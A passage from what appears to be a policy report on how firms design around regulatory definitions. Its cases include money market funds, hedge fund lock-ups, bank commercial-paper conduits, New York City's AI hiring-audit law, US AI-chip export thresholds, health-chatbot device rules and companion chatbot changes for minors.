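The funds remained after the caps ended and held more than $7 trillion by 2025. They also became vulnerable to runs, as banks have long been. In September 2008 a large fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, lost money on debt issued by Lehman Brothers, and its shares fell below a dollar. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the US Treasury had to guarantee them temporarily. Flaiszhaker's *Dissonance in Global Financial Law* compared the international rules that followed and found that the standards were stringent for banks but much weaker for money market funds, although both face runs. Flaiszhaker expects this difference to push more credit outside the banks.

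### Hedge funds and the two-year test

American investment advisers normally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but until 2010 the law exempted those who had fewer than fifteen clients and did not present themselves to the public as advisers. Managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for wealthy people and institutions, easily qualified because they could count each fund as a single client, even when they managed billions of dollars for hundreds of investors.

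In December 2004 the SEC adopted a rule that required advisers to a "private fund" to count its investors, rather than the fund itself, as clients. A fund met the definition if it relied on one of two exemptions from the law on investment companies, let investors redeem their money within two years of investing it, and attracted them on the strength of the adviser's skill. The SEC included the two-year condition to leave out private equity and venture capital funds, which usually hold investors' money for much longer.

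A fund was covered only if it met every condition of the test, and its manager could control one of them, the redemption period, by contract. Some hedge funds extended their lock-ups, the periods during which investors cannot withdraw, to just over two years. The SEC put hedge fund assets at roughly $870 billion when it adopted the rule, but it is uncertain how much of that money became subject to longer lock-ups. Longer lock-ups were a serious drawback for funds whose investors wanted access to their money, and many advisers registered.

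Investors who could not withdraw for two years found it harder to leave a badly run fund, and the adviser still escaped SEC inspection. But a fund with a long lock-up is less likely to have to sell its holdings in a panic. If the SEC had cared only about sudden withdrawals, a longer lock-up would have been a good redesign.

A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), about five months after advisers had to comply. Phillip Goldstein, a fund manager, argued that an adviser's client is the fund, whose interests may differ from those of any one investor. The court agreed that the SEC had not justified counting investors as clients for this purpose alone. As in *Dimension*, an agency had tried to close a gap by redefining a word in the statute.

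Congress repealed the fifteen-client exemption in 2010. Its new definition of a private fund dropped the redemption element, so a long lock-up no longer takes a fund outside it. Congress also exempted advisers who manage only venture capital funds, and the SEC's definition of those funds generally excludes any that let investors redeem at will. As with industrial loan companies, an element of the old definition returned as a condition of an exemption. It is now harder to exploit, because a hedge fund that locks up its investors' money must also invest mainly in young private companies and borrow very little to qualify.

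### Commercial paper conduits

International rules agreed in 1988 required banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The minimum for an ordinary corporate loan was 8% of the loan. The rules also covered promises to lend or to bear someone else's losses, but the treatment depended on the type of promise. A full guarantee against credit losses was treated like a loan, while a promise to lend for no more than a year initially required no capital.

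Banks used that difference by setting up conduits, companies with hardly any capital. A conduit bought loans and securities with money from selling commercial paper that came due within weeks or months. Investors would buy the paper only if a bank backed it. Many banks did so with a liquidity line of up to 364 days, renewed each year, instead of a credit guarantee. The line obliged the bank to repay investors if the conduit could not sell new paper, unless the assets had already defaulted. Since the paper usually came due long before a troubled asset reached formal default, investors had nearly the protection of a full guarantee.

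The saving is easy to calculate for $1 billion of corporate loans under the American rules.

| How the bank holds or supports the loans | Capital required before 2004 | Capital required from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | $80 million | $80 million |
| In a conduit with a full credit guarantee | $80 million | $80 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity line of up to one year | None | $8 million |

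Regulators responded in 2004 by counting 10% of a short liquidity line when calculating capital, so a bank needed capital equal to 0.8% of the line (10% of the standard 8%). New accounting standards, written after the collapse of the energy company Enron, would have brought many conduits back onto banks' balance sheets, but the regulators let banks leave those assets out of the capital calculation. The market then roughly doubled in three years.

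*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that commercial banks had used conduits to securitise $1.3 trillion of assets while insuring those assets with explicit guarantees. Banks designed the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, and banks with less capital did this more, which supports the paper's conclusion that avoiding the requirements was an important motive. Spain and Portugal required the same capital whether or not the assets were in a conduit, and their banks did not sponsor conduits.

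The design-around left the harm where it was. When investors stopped buying the paper in August 2007, banks had to honour their promises. Acharya and colleagues found that most of the loss fell on the banks and little on outside investors, and that the shares of the more heavily exposed banks did worse as the crisis began. The evidence on the second of the two questions is clearer here than for most design-arounds, because the losses showed who had carried the risk.

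Regulators had some warning, because a 1999 paper for the international committee that wrote the rules described the practice. In Risk&Regulation (2013), the sociologist Matthias Thiemann offers two explanations for their restraint. First, national regulators did not want to put their own banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Second, they calculated capital from the banks' consolidated accounts without following the arguments between banks and auditors over which entities belonged in them, so most of the conduits and similar vehicles were already missing from the figures they received.

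From 2010 American banks had to include the conduits they controlled in their capital calculations. Conduits still exist, in a much smaller market.

### How much activity lies outside

Despite these episodes, the share of assets at institutions without prudential supervision, which aims to keep institutions sound, has fallen over the long run. By 2020 it was down about ten percentage points, to 25%, according to the Federal Reserve study by Arseneau and colleagues.

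The figure depends heavily on what counts as supervised. Money market funds count as supervised because the SEC oversees them, so savings that moved from banks to those funds are not counted as leaving supervision. Pension funds count as unsupervised, although few people would call them a way to avoid banking law. The data also omit hedge funds and private equity firms that, by one estimate, hold assets equal to about 12% of annual American output.

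The paper's evidence on timing fits the episodes better. Credit booms tended to coincide with growth in the supervised share over the first twenty years of the data, but the relationship reversed over the next twenty, and unsupervised institutions played a larger role in the boom before 2008. A long-run average can hide large changes in the years that matter most. Within the supervised group, the share of assets held by banks and similar institutions fell from about two-thirds in the early 1980s to about one-third.

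Banks also keep financial ties to firms outside the banking rules. The FDIC (2026) reports that bank loans to financial firms that do not take deposits grew from $56 billion in early 2010, less than 1% of bank lending, to $1.32 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 10%. The economist Gustavo Pessoa argues in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that trouble at such firms can reach banks through credit lines, clearing and other services even when the banks have plenty of capital. However, lending to a nonbank is not in itself a design-around, and the total does not show why the borrowers operate outside the banking rules.

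### What customers gained

Some of these products were better for customers than what the rules allowed. In 1981, when prices were rising by about 10% a year, a saver with $5,000 in an ordinary bank account earned about $260 at the capped rate. A money market fund paying 15% would have earned her $750. Wealthy people could already buy Treasury bills or large certificates of deposit at market rates, so the cap hurt people with modest savings most.

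The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended nonbank banks in 1987, arguing that they were a symptom of banks' uncertain role in a more competitive market. Congress accepted part of that argument in 1994, when it removed most of the federal barriers to interstate banking that banks had used these institutions to get around.

Even so, a design-around is often a clumsy way to deliver a benefit. *Loophole Mining and Lobbying*, a textbook chapter, observes that a nonbank bank was much less efficient than a real branch would have been. Banking companies told GAO much the same, and said they would have preferred permission to open across state lines. Customers are better off if they can get both a checking account and a business loan from one branch than if a definition forces them to deal with two institutions.

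The conduits are harder to defend on these grounds. They may have made some loans cheaper, but largely by letting banks hold less capital against risks they still bore. Money market funds fall somewhere in between, because savers gained from them for decades but taxpayers guaranteed them in 2008.

When many customers leave regulated products for unregulated ones, drafters therefore have reason to examine the rule as well as the definition. Savers left the banks because the cap cost them money. If adults left a regulated AI companion for an unregulated one because the first interrupted them every few minutes, the legislature would have to decide whether the interruptions were worth keeping before it widened the definition.

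### Where the comparison with chatbots weakens

One dollar is as good as another, so a depositor does not care whether her check draws on a demand deposit or a NOW account, as long as the shop accepts it. Chatbot users, however, care about many of the features in statutory definitions. A companion chatbot is worse if it forgets its user every night, so a firm loses more by dropping memory than a bank lost by reserving the right to require notice before a withdrawal.

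That difference applies to only some elements. The table pairs each financial change with the chatbot change that has the most similar effect on the customer.

| Financial change | What the customer noticed | Nearest change to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving an unused right to notice | Almost nothing | Rewriting the documents that state why the system keeps notes |
| Moving business loans to a sister company | A different office or contract | Moving a chatbot from its own app into a messaging service |
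| Extending a lock-up beyond two years | No access to the money for longer | Removing memory between sessions |
| Replacing a credit guarantee with a liquidity line | Almost nothing, until the crisis | Replacing a question about feelings with a statement that invites the same answer |

The financial record is therefore a good guide to elements of a definition that depend on documents, contracts or phrasing. It is a weaker guide to elements that depend on features users value. The closest case is the hedge fund lock-up, a burdensome change that many advisers did not make.

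Most chatbot laws also cost much less to comply with than bank capital rules. If capital cost a bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money (an invented figure), moving $1 billion of loans into a conduit after 2004 released $72 million of capital and saved $3.6 million a year. The saving grew in proportion to the amount moved, so a bank that moved $50 billion saved $180 million a year.

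A notice that the user is talking to a machine costs about the same to build for a thousand users as for ten million. A crisis protocol costs more as use grows, particularly if people review the conversations, but large operators can spread much of the expense across their users. Under a law like New York's article 47, many operators would therefore gain little by getting outside its definition, however weak it is. The financial cases are more relevant to restrictions on the product itself, such as those in California's vetoed AB 1064, because the engagement lost grows with the size of the business, as the cost of capital does for financial firms.

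In other respects a chatbot firm can leave a legal definition more easily than a bank could. A company that wanted a national nonbank bank had to apply for a charter, wait for an answer and sometimes accept conditions. Regulators imposed moratoria while Congress debated, and auditors could count the 441 applications. An American chatbot firm can change its instructions to the model in an afternoon without telling anyone. A regulator may not learn of the redesign until someone complains, and there may never be a comparable count of redesigns. China requires a safety assessment before launch, which is closer to the banking model.

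Harm also spreads more easily between financial firms than between chatbot firms. A regulated bank can still suffer when conduits or money market funds collapse, because it holds the same assets and borrows in the same markets. If one companion chatbot firm escapes the law, its own users lose protection, but a compliant firm's users generally keep theirs. A definition that lets a tenth of the market escape may therefore be tolerable for chatbots, though not for banks, if the most vulnerable users are not concentrated in that tenth.

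Finally, firms regulated as banks had strong reasons to want the gaps in the legal definition of a bank closed. Small banks feared that Sears or a large New York bank would take their deposits. Their trade association pressed Congress to act, and insurance agents took the same side. Chatbot operators that face only light duties lose little when a rival avoids those duties, so a legislature may hear less from them about a gap in its definition and more from the firms that use the gap.

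## What AI firms and users have done at earlier definitional lines

A few AI rules with functional or measured tests have been in force long enough for us to see how firms and users responded to them. The evidence is strongest when a firm changed a product, the new version fell just outside the definition, and published figures or the firm's own statements show why it made the change. A low count of complying firms is weaker evidence, because it could reflect avoidance or something else. In some fields, there is little evidence beyond lawyers' predictions.

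### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems.

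New York City's AI hiring law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this part of the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. All three tests depend on how the employer uses the tool, which the employer can change without altering the software.

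Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score worth 40% of the total, an interview worth 30% and a written test worth 30% (invented figures). The employer needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33%, 33% and 34%, the software no longer counts for more than any other criterion, and the employer can argue that the law does not apply. An applicant who scores 50 from the software and 80 on each of the other two parts would move from 68 points to about 70. If the software scores women unfairly low, it would still lower their totals, but by slightly less.

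*Auditing Work* (2024) examined the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" criterion, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves out of scope. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. The study also drew on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral observers.

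#### What the missing audits mean

For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as if they were looking for work. They spent up to half an hour on each employer and also checked its pages on two job sites. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

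Those numbers do not show that the other employers avoided the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, had not heard of the law, or were waiting for an auditor. An employer might have posted its report somewhere the students did not look, or emailed its notices after people applied, so the students, who did not apply, could not see them. An employer might also have paid for an audit and kept the results private, which would be a breach. The explanation closest to avoidance is that an employer had decided its tool was out of scope, and it might have been right. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the employers that are required to, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance".

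The employers' replies are more informative. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The replies do not show how many of the 23 used hiring software, or whether any had changed how they used it so that the law would not apply. One company said it used covered tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs based in New York City. This is the clearest observed response to the definition. It is a withdrawal rather than a design-around because the software no longer affects those applicants.

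Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports other withdrawals, citing employment lawyer Michael Schulman, who said some employers had given up AI tools altogether. Some of his clients worried that this would leave them with less diverse applicants, since their industries have often hired through alumni networks. Removing a biased tool may do little for candidates if a biased recruiter replaces it. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, said many employers were escaping the law by claiming some human involvement. The critics had predicted this, but the article does not identify an employer that did it.

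Claiming human involvement also protects employers less than some of them seem to think. Several websites in the Cornell study stated that the company did not rely solely on automated tools. That does not exempt a tool under the city's rules, which can still cover it if it is given more weight than any other factor. An employer that relied on such a statement may have broken the law.

Another reason for employers not to publish an audit is that it could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, even though the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that level. Auditors told the *Auditing Work* researchers that many tools on the market,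 perhaps most, fail the 80% test, and that some clients had paid for audits and declined to post them. One employer took down a report with ratios below 80% before the Cornell searches began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

The cost of compliance, C in the inequality that describes a firm's choice, therefore includes the risk of a much larger lawsuit. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and for a long time employers had little reason to expect a fine.

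#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's public hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. The near absence of complaints, which the city had cited, is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

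All 32 companies had already published audits. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city took the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence, so they show flawed compliance by firms that accepted that the law applied to them, but provide no evidence about firms that posted no audit.

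The agency accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The state's auditors concluded that the law allows the agency to investigate on its own initiative and that the city rarely did so, whereas *Null Compliance* had described an agency without that power.

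Published audits are hard to count because no central register exists. A crowd-sourced list had 25 companies in September 2024, two of which had removed their reports. Metaxa (2025) collected 116 public audits dating from July 2023 to early November 2024. The number may be higher because more employers had begun to comply or because the search was more thorough.

Enforcement is becoming more likely. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner with an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. While nobody asked employers how they weighted a software score, they could ignore the law at little risk and had no need to redesign anything. If investigators begin asking, more employers may change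 the weights.

The evidence from Local Law 144 is consistent with design-arounds but does not document one. It does document at least one withdrawal.

### Chips built to fit under a number

US controls on AI chip exports to China provide much better evidence because the government defined covered chips by published measurements, so anyone with a chip's specifications can calculate how far it is from the line.

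In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip below either threshold needed no licence under this rule.

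Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, had a processing score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score and a link speed of 400. It did the same with its newer H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test.

The slower link was a handicap, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but engineers could reduce its effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and described in its technical report how it organised the work to limit traffic between chips. V3 was among the strongest open models of its time, so the redesign preserved much of what the rule was meant to deny China.

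In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the link speed from the test. Any chip that scored at least 4,800 was now covered, including both Chinese versions. The department also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that firms could not avoid the rule by selling several smaller chips in place of a large one. A data-centre chip was covered if it scored at least 2,400 and had a density of at least 1.6, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 3.2. Some of these weaker chips qualified for a lighter procedure in which the exporter notified the government.

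Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its score was 2,368 (296 × 8), just under 2,400. The chip measured about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips in its range.

| Chip | Processing score | Second measure | Distance from the line it avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Link speed 600 | None: covered in 2022 |
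| A800 | 4,992 | Link speed 400 | 33% below the link limit |
| H100 | 15,832 | Link speed 900 | None: covered in 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Link speed 400 | 33% below the link limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | Density 2.9 | 1.3% below the score limit, 9% below the density limit |
| RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 | Not marketed for data centres | About 2% below the score limit |

The last row is a gaming card. The 2023 rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their score was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so the company made a version for China with fewer working processor cores.

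Nvidia reduced the H20's capabilities far more than the A800's. The H20's score was 15% of the H100's, which made it a poor choice for training large models, so the redesign removed much of the harm the government was worried about. But the rule did not measure memory speed, which often limits how quickly a trained model can produce text, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. The H20 was therefore better for running models than its score suggested, and running them became more important as firms built systems that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

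Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 and any chip matching its memory or link speed needed a licence. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and commitments it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

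In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for China case by case if a chip's score was below 21,000 and its memory speed was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a score of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800, each about a quarter below the limit. Nvidia had designed the H200 for the general market, so this time the government had set limits that fitted an existing product.

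The A800, H800 and H20 are documented cases of Nvidia redesigning chips to fit within a rule's limits. They also show that a firm may respond to a repaired definition by redesigning to the new limits, though the repair can still be an improvement. The 2023 rule made Nvidia give up most of its chip's processing power, whereas the 2022 rule had made it reduce the A100's link speed by only a third.

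### When a health chatbot becomes a medical device

Medical-device law resembles the companion statutes more closely, because it depends on what a product is for and what it does in conversation. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a product's status depends mainly on whether the manufacturer intends a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The same wooden stick is a food accessory in an ice lolly and a medical device when a doctor uses it to hold down a tongue. Regulators assess the intended purpose as well as reading the manufacturer's description of it.

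In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) worked through the consequences for a chatbot that supports people recovering from a stroke. Two specialists in human-computer interaction listed the design choices and assessed each one, and four legal scholars reviewed the results over three rounds. The table gives some of their examples. Each row assumes that nothing else about the chatbot gives it a medical purpose.

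| Design choice | Probably not a medical device | Probably a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Lists common symptoms of a stroke | Judges whether the user's symptoms are a stroke |
| Directness | Reads out the time for a pill from the user's record | Tells the user that the time they have in mind is wrong |
| Personalisation | Gives packing advice to anyone who mentions travel | Gives reminders based on the user's high blood pressure |
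| Proactivity | Shows everyone the same daily tip | Predicts that the user's prescription is running out |
| Setting | An app store, with no disease named | A hospital, which gives it to stroke patients at discharge |

Neither personalisation nor proactivity alone makes a chatbot a medical device. A chatbot that only displays a user's own appointments or records is unlikely to be one, and many wellness apps that are not devices send unprompted tips. These features matter because they can suggest that the chatbot is meant to guide treatment. The chatbot's role matters more, and regulators judge it by function rather than name, since a product called an "AI doctor" might only provide general education and a modestly named one might act as a clinician. If a chatbot has several roles, regulators normally assess it by the one with the highest medical risk. A repeated pattern of stray replies can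 change its status, but a single one does not.

Makers face much heavier legal requirements once a chatbot crosses the line. A chatbot that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. Its maker needs clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by an outside body. The chatbot also becomes a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

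Some ways of staying outside the definition would leave the risk to patients almost unchanged. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a blood thinner in the morning, and the record says noon. A chatbot that reads out the record and one that corrects the patient convey the same fact. If the record is out of date, both could lead the patient to take the pill at the wrong time. The maker could easily change the wording from one to the other. The setting matters even more than the wording. A maker could offer the same chatbot through an app store instead of a hospital and drop any mention of stroke. Patients would then use it without the hospital's follow-up, which could make it more dangerous.

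Other changes would probably help. A maker can avoid the AI Act, but not the device rules, by replacing the language model with a fixed decision tree. The chatbot would be less flexible, but clinicians could check every answer in advance. A chatbot that tells everyone with certain warning signs to seek emergency care, instead of judging their symptoms, also makes fewer individual judgements that could be wrong.

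These are predictions by researchers, and no regulator or court has ruled on the examples. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count from September 2024 that found 1,055 customised health chatbots, none approved as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia. Yet 59% presented themselves as some kind of medical expert. As with the missing hiring audits, the count doesn't show how many were lawfully outside the definition and how many were breaking the rules.

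#### A human reviewer in the United States

American law makes the reviewer's role part of the definition. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions has not counted as a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic equipment or similar patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
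3. It supports recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A maker can therefore take some software outside the device rules by placing a doctor between its output and the patient. Yew and colleagues cite this as a precedent for doing the same under the AI Act. The American exclusion is harder to abuse than that comparison suggests, because the doctor must be able to understand the reasons for a recommendation. But the law only requires the software to make this review possible, and the patient doesn't benefit if a busy doctor accepts the recommendation without reading the reasons.

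The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, has changed how strictly it reads these conditions. Its 2022 guidance generally treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device. A maker could avoid this by adding alternatives that no sensible doctor would choose. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Makers no longer have that reason to add such alternatives, but more software now reaches doctors without FDA review.

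A chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exclusion, because the third condition requires a professional. Its maker would have to argue that it offers only general wellness or educational information, much as in Europe. Human review also counts for less under EU law. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, it may keep a system out of the higher risk classes, but software that supports treatment decisions remains in Class IIa or above.

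Under the American exclusion, a human reviewer can change a product's legal status. Firms may have added reviewers mainly for that purpose, but this remains unconfirmed, since many hospitals would want a doctor to check the output anyway.

### Companion services that changed features for children

Companion firms have made large, visible changes for children, mostly under several pressures at once. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. By then families had filed several lawsuits against the company, California had just enacted SB 243, and senators had proposed a federal ban, the GUARD Act. The company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then removed the feature for them in late November.

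Character.AI gave up more than SB 243 required, so this was not a design-around of the law. The lawsuits are a likelier cause than the law's definition, since leaving the law's scope would not have ended them.

The company replaced the chats with "Stories", interactive fiction in which teenagers choose characters and a premise, then make decisions as the plot unfolds. A teenager can still spend time with a favourite character but has much less room to confide in it. Since the lawsuits concern long private conversations, the change probably removed much of the alleged harm for users the company correctly identified as minors. A 15-year-old who passed as an adult would have kept the chats, and others could switch to another service. There is no good public measure of how many did either.

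Meta's change was narrower. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant, with protections for their age. The characters were the feature that most resembled a companion, and suspending them removes any harm that comes from the persona. But a lonely teenager can also confide in the assistant, so part of the harm remains if it comes from confiding in a system that agrees too readily.

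In September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine sued over ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced controls that let a parent turn off memory and set hours when a teenager cannot use the service. Memory stayed on unless a parent turned it off, whereas California will require it to be off by default in children's companion chatbots in 2027. The controls work only if the parent and teenager link their accounts, so they are least likely to help a child whose parents don't know about the child's conversations with ChatGPT.

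An older case shows that removing a feature can hurt existing users. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. That month the app stopped erotic role-play for users generally. Many adults said their companion had become cold or seemed like a different person, and some described grief. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The timing of the removal is consistent with a response to the regulator, but the company was also under other pressures. Removing the feature reduced children's exposure to sexual content but left the emotional relationship in place.

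All four firms changed what children could do, but none of the changes is a documented attempt to fall just outside a companion chatbot definition. There is almost no direct evidence about the companion statutes. New York's article 47 has applied only since November 2025 and SB 243 only since January 2026, and there is no well-documented case of a firm removing memory or unprompted emotional questions to escape either law. The absence of such cases is weak evidence that the definitions are holding. The laws impose light duties, so firms have little reason to avoid them, and a chatbot has no specification sheet on which an outsider could spot the equivalent of a score of 2,368.

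Researchers could look for such changes by running matched test accounts in New York and in a state without a companion law, then comparing how often the chatbot recalls earlier sessions or asks about feelings. A change found only in New York would resemble the response of the employer that stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city only. This comparison would miss a firm that made the same change everywhere, so the tests would need to begin before a law takes effect. For the states whose laws start in 2027, little time is left to record what the products do now.

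## Choosing between rules for activities and rules for firms

Most of the rules examined so far define a product or a practice, and firms responded by changing that product or practice. A legislature can instead regulate the firm, which is often harder to change. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who engages in specified conduct. An entity-based rule applies to a firm as a whole because of its size, spending or role. A speed limit, for example, is activity-based. A requirement that large haulage companies employ a safety manager is entity-based, and it applies even to a company whose drivers never speed.

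Financial regulators have debated this choice at length, especially since large technology companies began offering payments and loans. Some of the clearest work comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

### When each type fits

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify a rule by what the regulator looks at when setting it. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house depends only on the lending, so it is activity-based. A capital requirement is entity-based because it covers more than one activity, relating a bank's loans to the way the bank funds itself. A mortgage cap that applies only to banks is still activity-based, but it is open to arbitrage because other lenders can make the same loans.

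An activity-based rule fits when trouble in an activity causes the harm and the regulator can constrain that activity without considering the rest of the firm. An entity-based rule fits when the harm comes from a firm's failure or from how its activities combine. For example, taking deposits is fairly safe if the money sits in a vault, and long-term lending is fairly safe if the lender uses its own money. But a bank that funds long-term loans with deposits can fail in a day, because its depositors can ask for their money long before its borrowers have to repay.

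In *Regulating fintech*, Restoy (2021), the institute's chairman, applied the same reasoning to whole fields of policy. He saw no reason to distinguish between types of provider in consumer protection or the prevention of money laundering. A customer misled about a loan suffers the same harm whether the lender is a bank or an app. He favoured entity-based rules for financial stability and parts of competition policy. For example, a firm that sells both an operating system and a browser can use one to promote the other, and a rule about browsers alone would not address that.

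### Same activity, different risk

Banks competing with technology companies often call for "same activity, same risk, same regulation". *Implementing the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation"* (2021), from the research arm of the Spanish bank BBVA, calls the principle key to a level playing field. Restoy's main objection is that firms doing the same thing can create different risks, and he uses lending as his example. Suppose three firms each lend $100 million to small businesses and lose $10 million of it (invented figures).

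| Where the firm got the $100 million | Who bears the $10 million loss | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Its owners | The owners | Little outside the firm |
| $5 million from owners, $95 million from long-term bonds | Owners and bondholders, $5 million each | A bankruptcy, with time to sell the loans |
| $5 million from owners, $95 million from deposits | Owners, and depositors or their insurer, $5 million each | A run, a hurried sale of the loans and losses at other banks |

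A rule about lending would treat all three alike, although only the third needs the full set of banking rules. Supporters of the principle can fairly reply that it applies only when the risk is also the same, so it never required identical treatment here. But a regulator can establish whether the risk is the same only by looking at how each firm funds itself, which means examining the whole firm. Borio and colleagues suggest specifying in the principle which type of regulation is needed, instead of assuming that a shared activity needs an activity-based rule.

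They also dispute that activity-based rules must treat competitors equally. If one company handles 60% of a country's payments and another handles 1%, an hour-long outage at the first does far more damage. A rule about payments could therefore set stricter standards for the first company and still be activity-based.

Restoy concludes that regulators should rely more on entity-based rules for big technology companies. He notes that although money laundering rules, which are activity-based, cover nearly every provider of financial services, there is a sense that supervisors enforce them more strictly against banks. An activity-based rule may therefore constrain mainly the firms that supervisors already inspect, even if it applies to everyone.

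Others want to extend activity-based rules. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pessoa argues for an additional layer of oversight that follows borrowing and short-term funding across banks, funds and dealers. He would begin by collecting data on the links between them, and he would not regulate every fund like a bank. A reporting duty is cheap to comply with, so it gives firms less reason to restructure than a capital requirement does.

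### Designating firms one at a time

The United States has tried both approaches. In 2008 the government rescued AIG, an insurance group whose derivatives business had taken on obligations the group could not meet. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, but no agency effectively supervised the whole group. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's.

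The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurers Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. None of the four is still designated.

FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) records that GE Capital disposed of about $272 billion of assets after 2012, including its American banks and its consumer lending. The company had been the largest American issuer of commercial paper, and it cut the amount outstanding from $43 billion to $5 billion. Its total short-term funding fell from $98 billion to $14 billion. The council rescinded its determination on the company in June 2016.

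MetLife sued, and in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) ordered the council to rescind the designation on two grounds. The council had said in its own guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress and whether the resulting damage to the economy would be significant, but it departed from both standards without admitting the change. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018.

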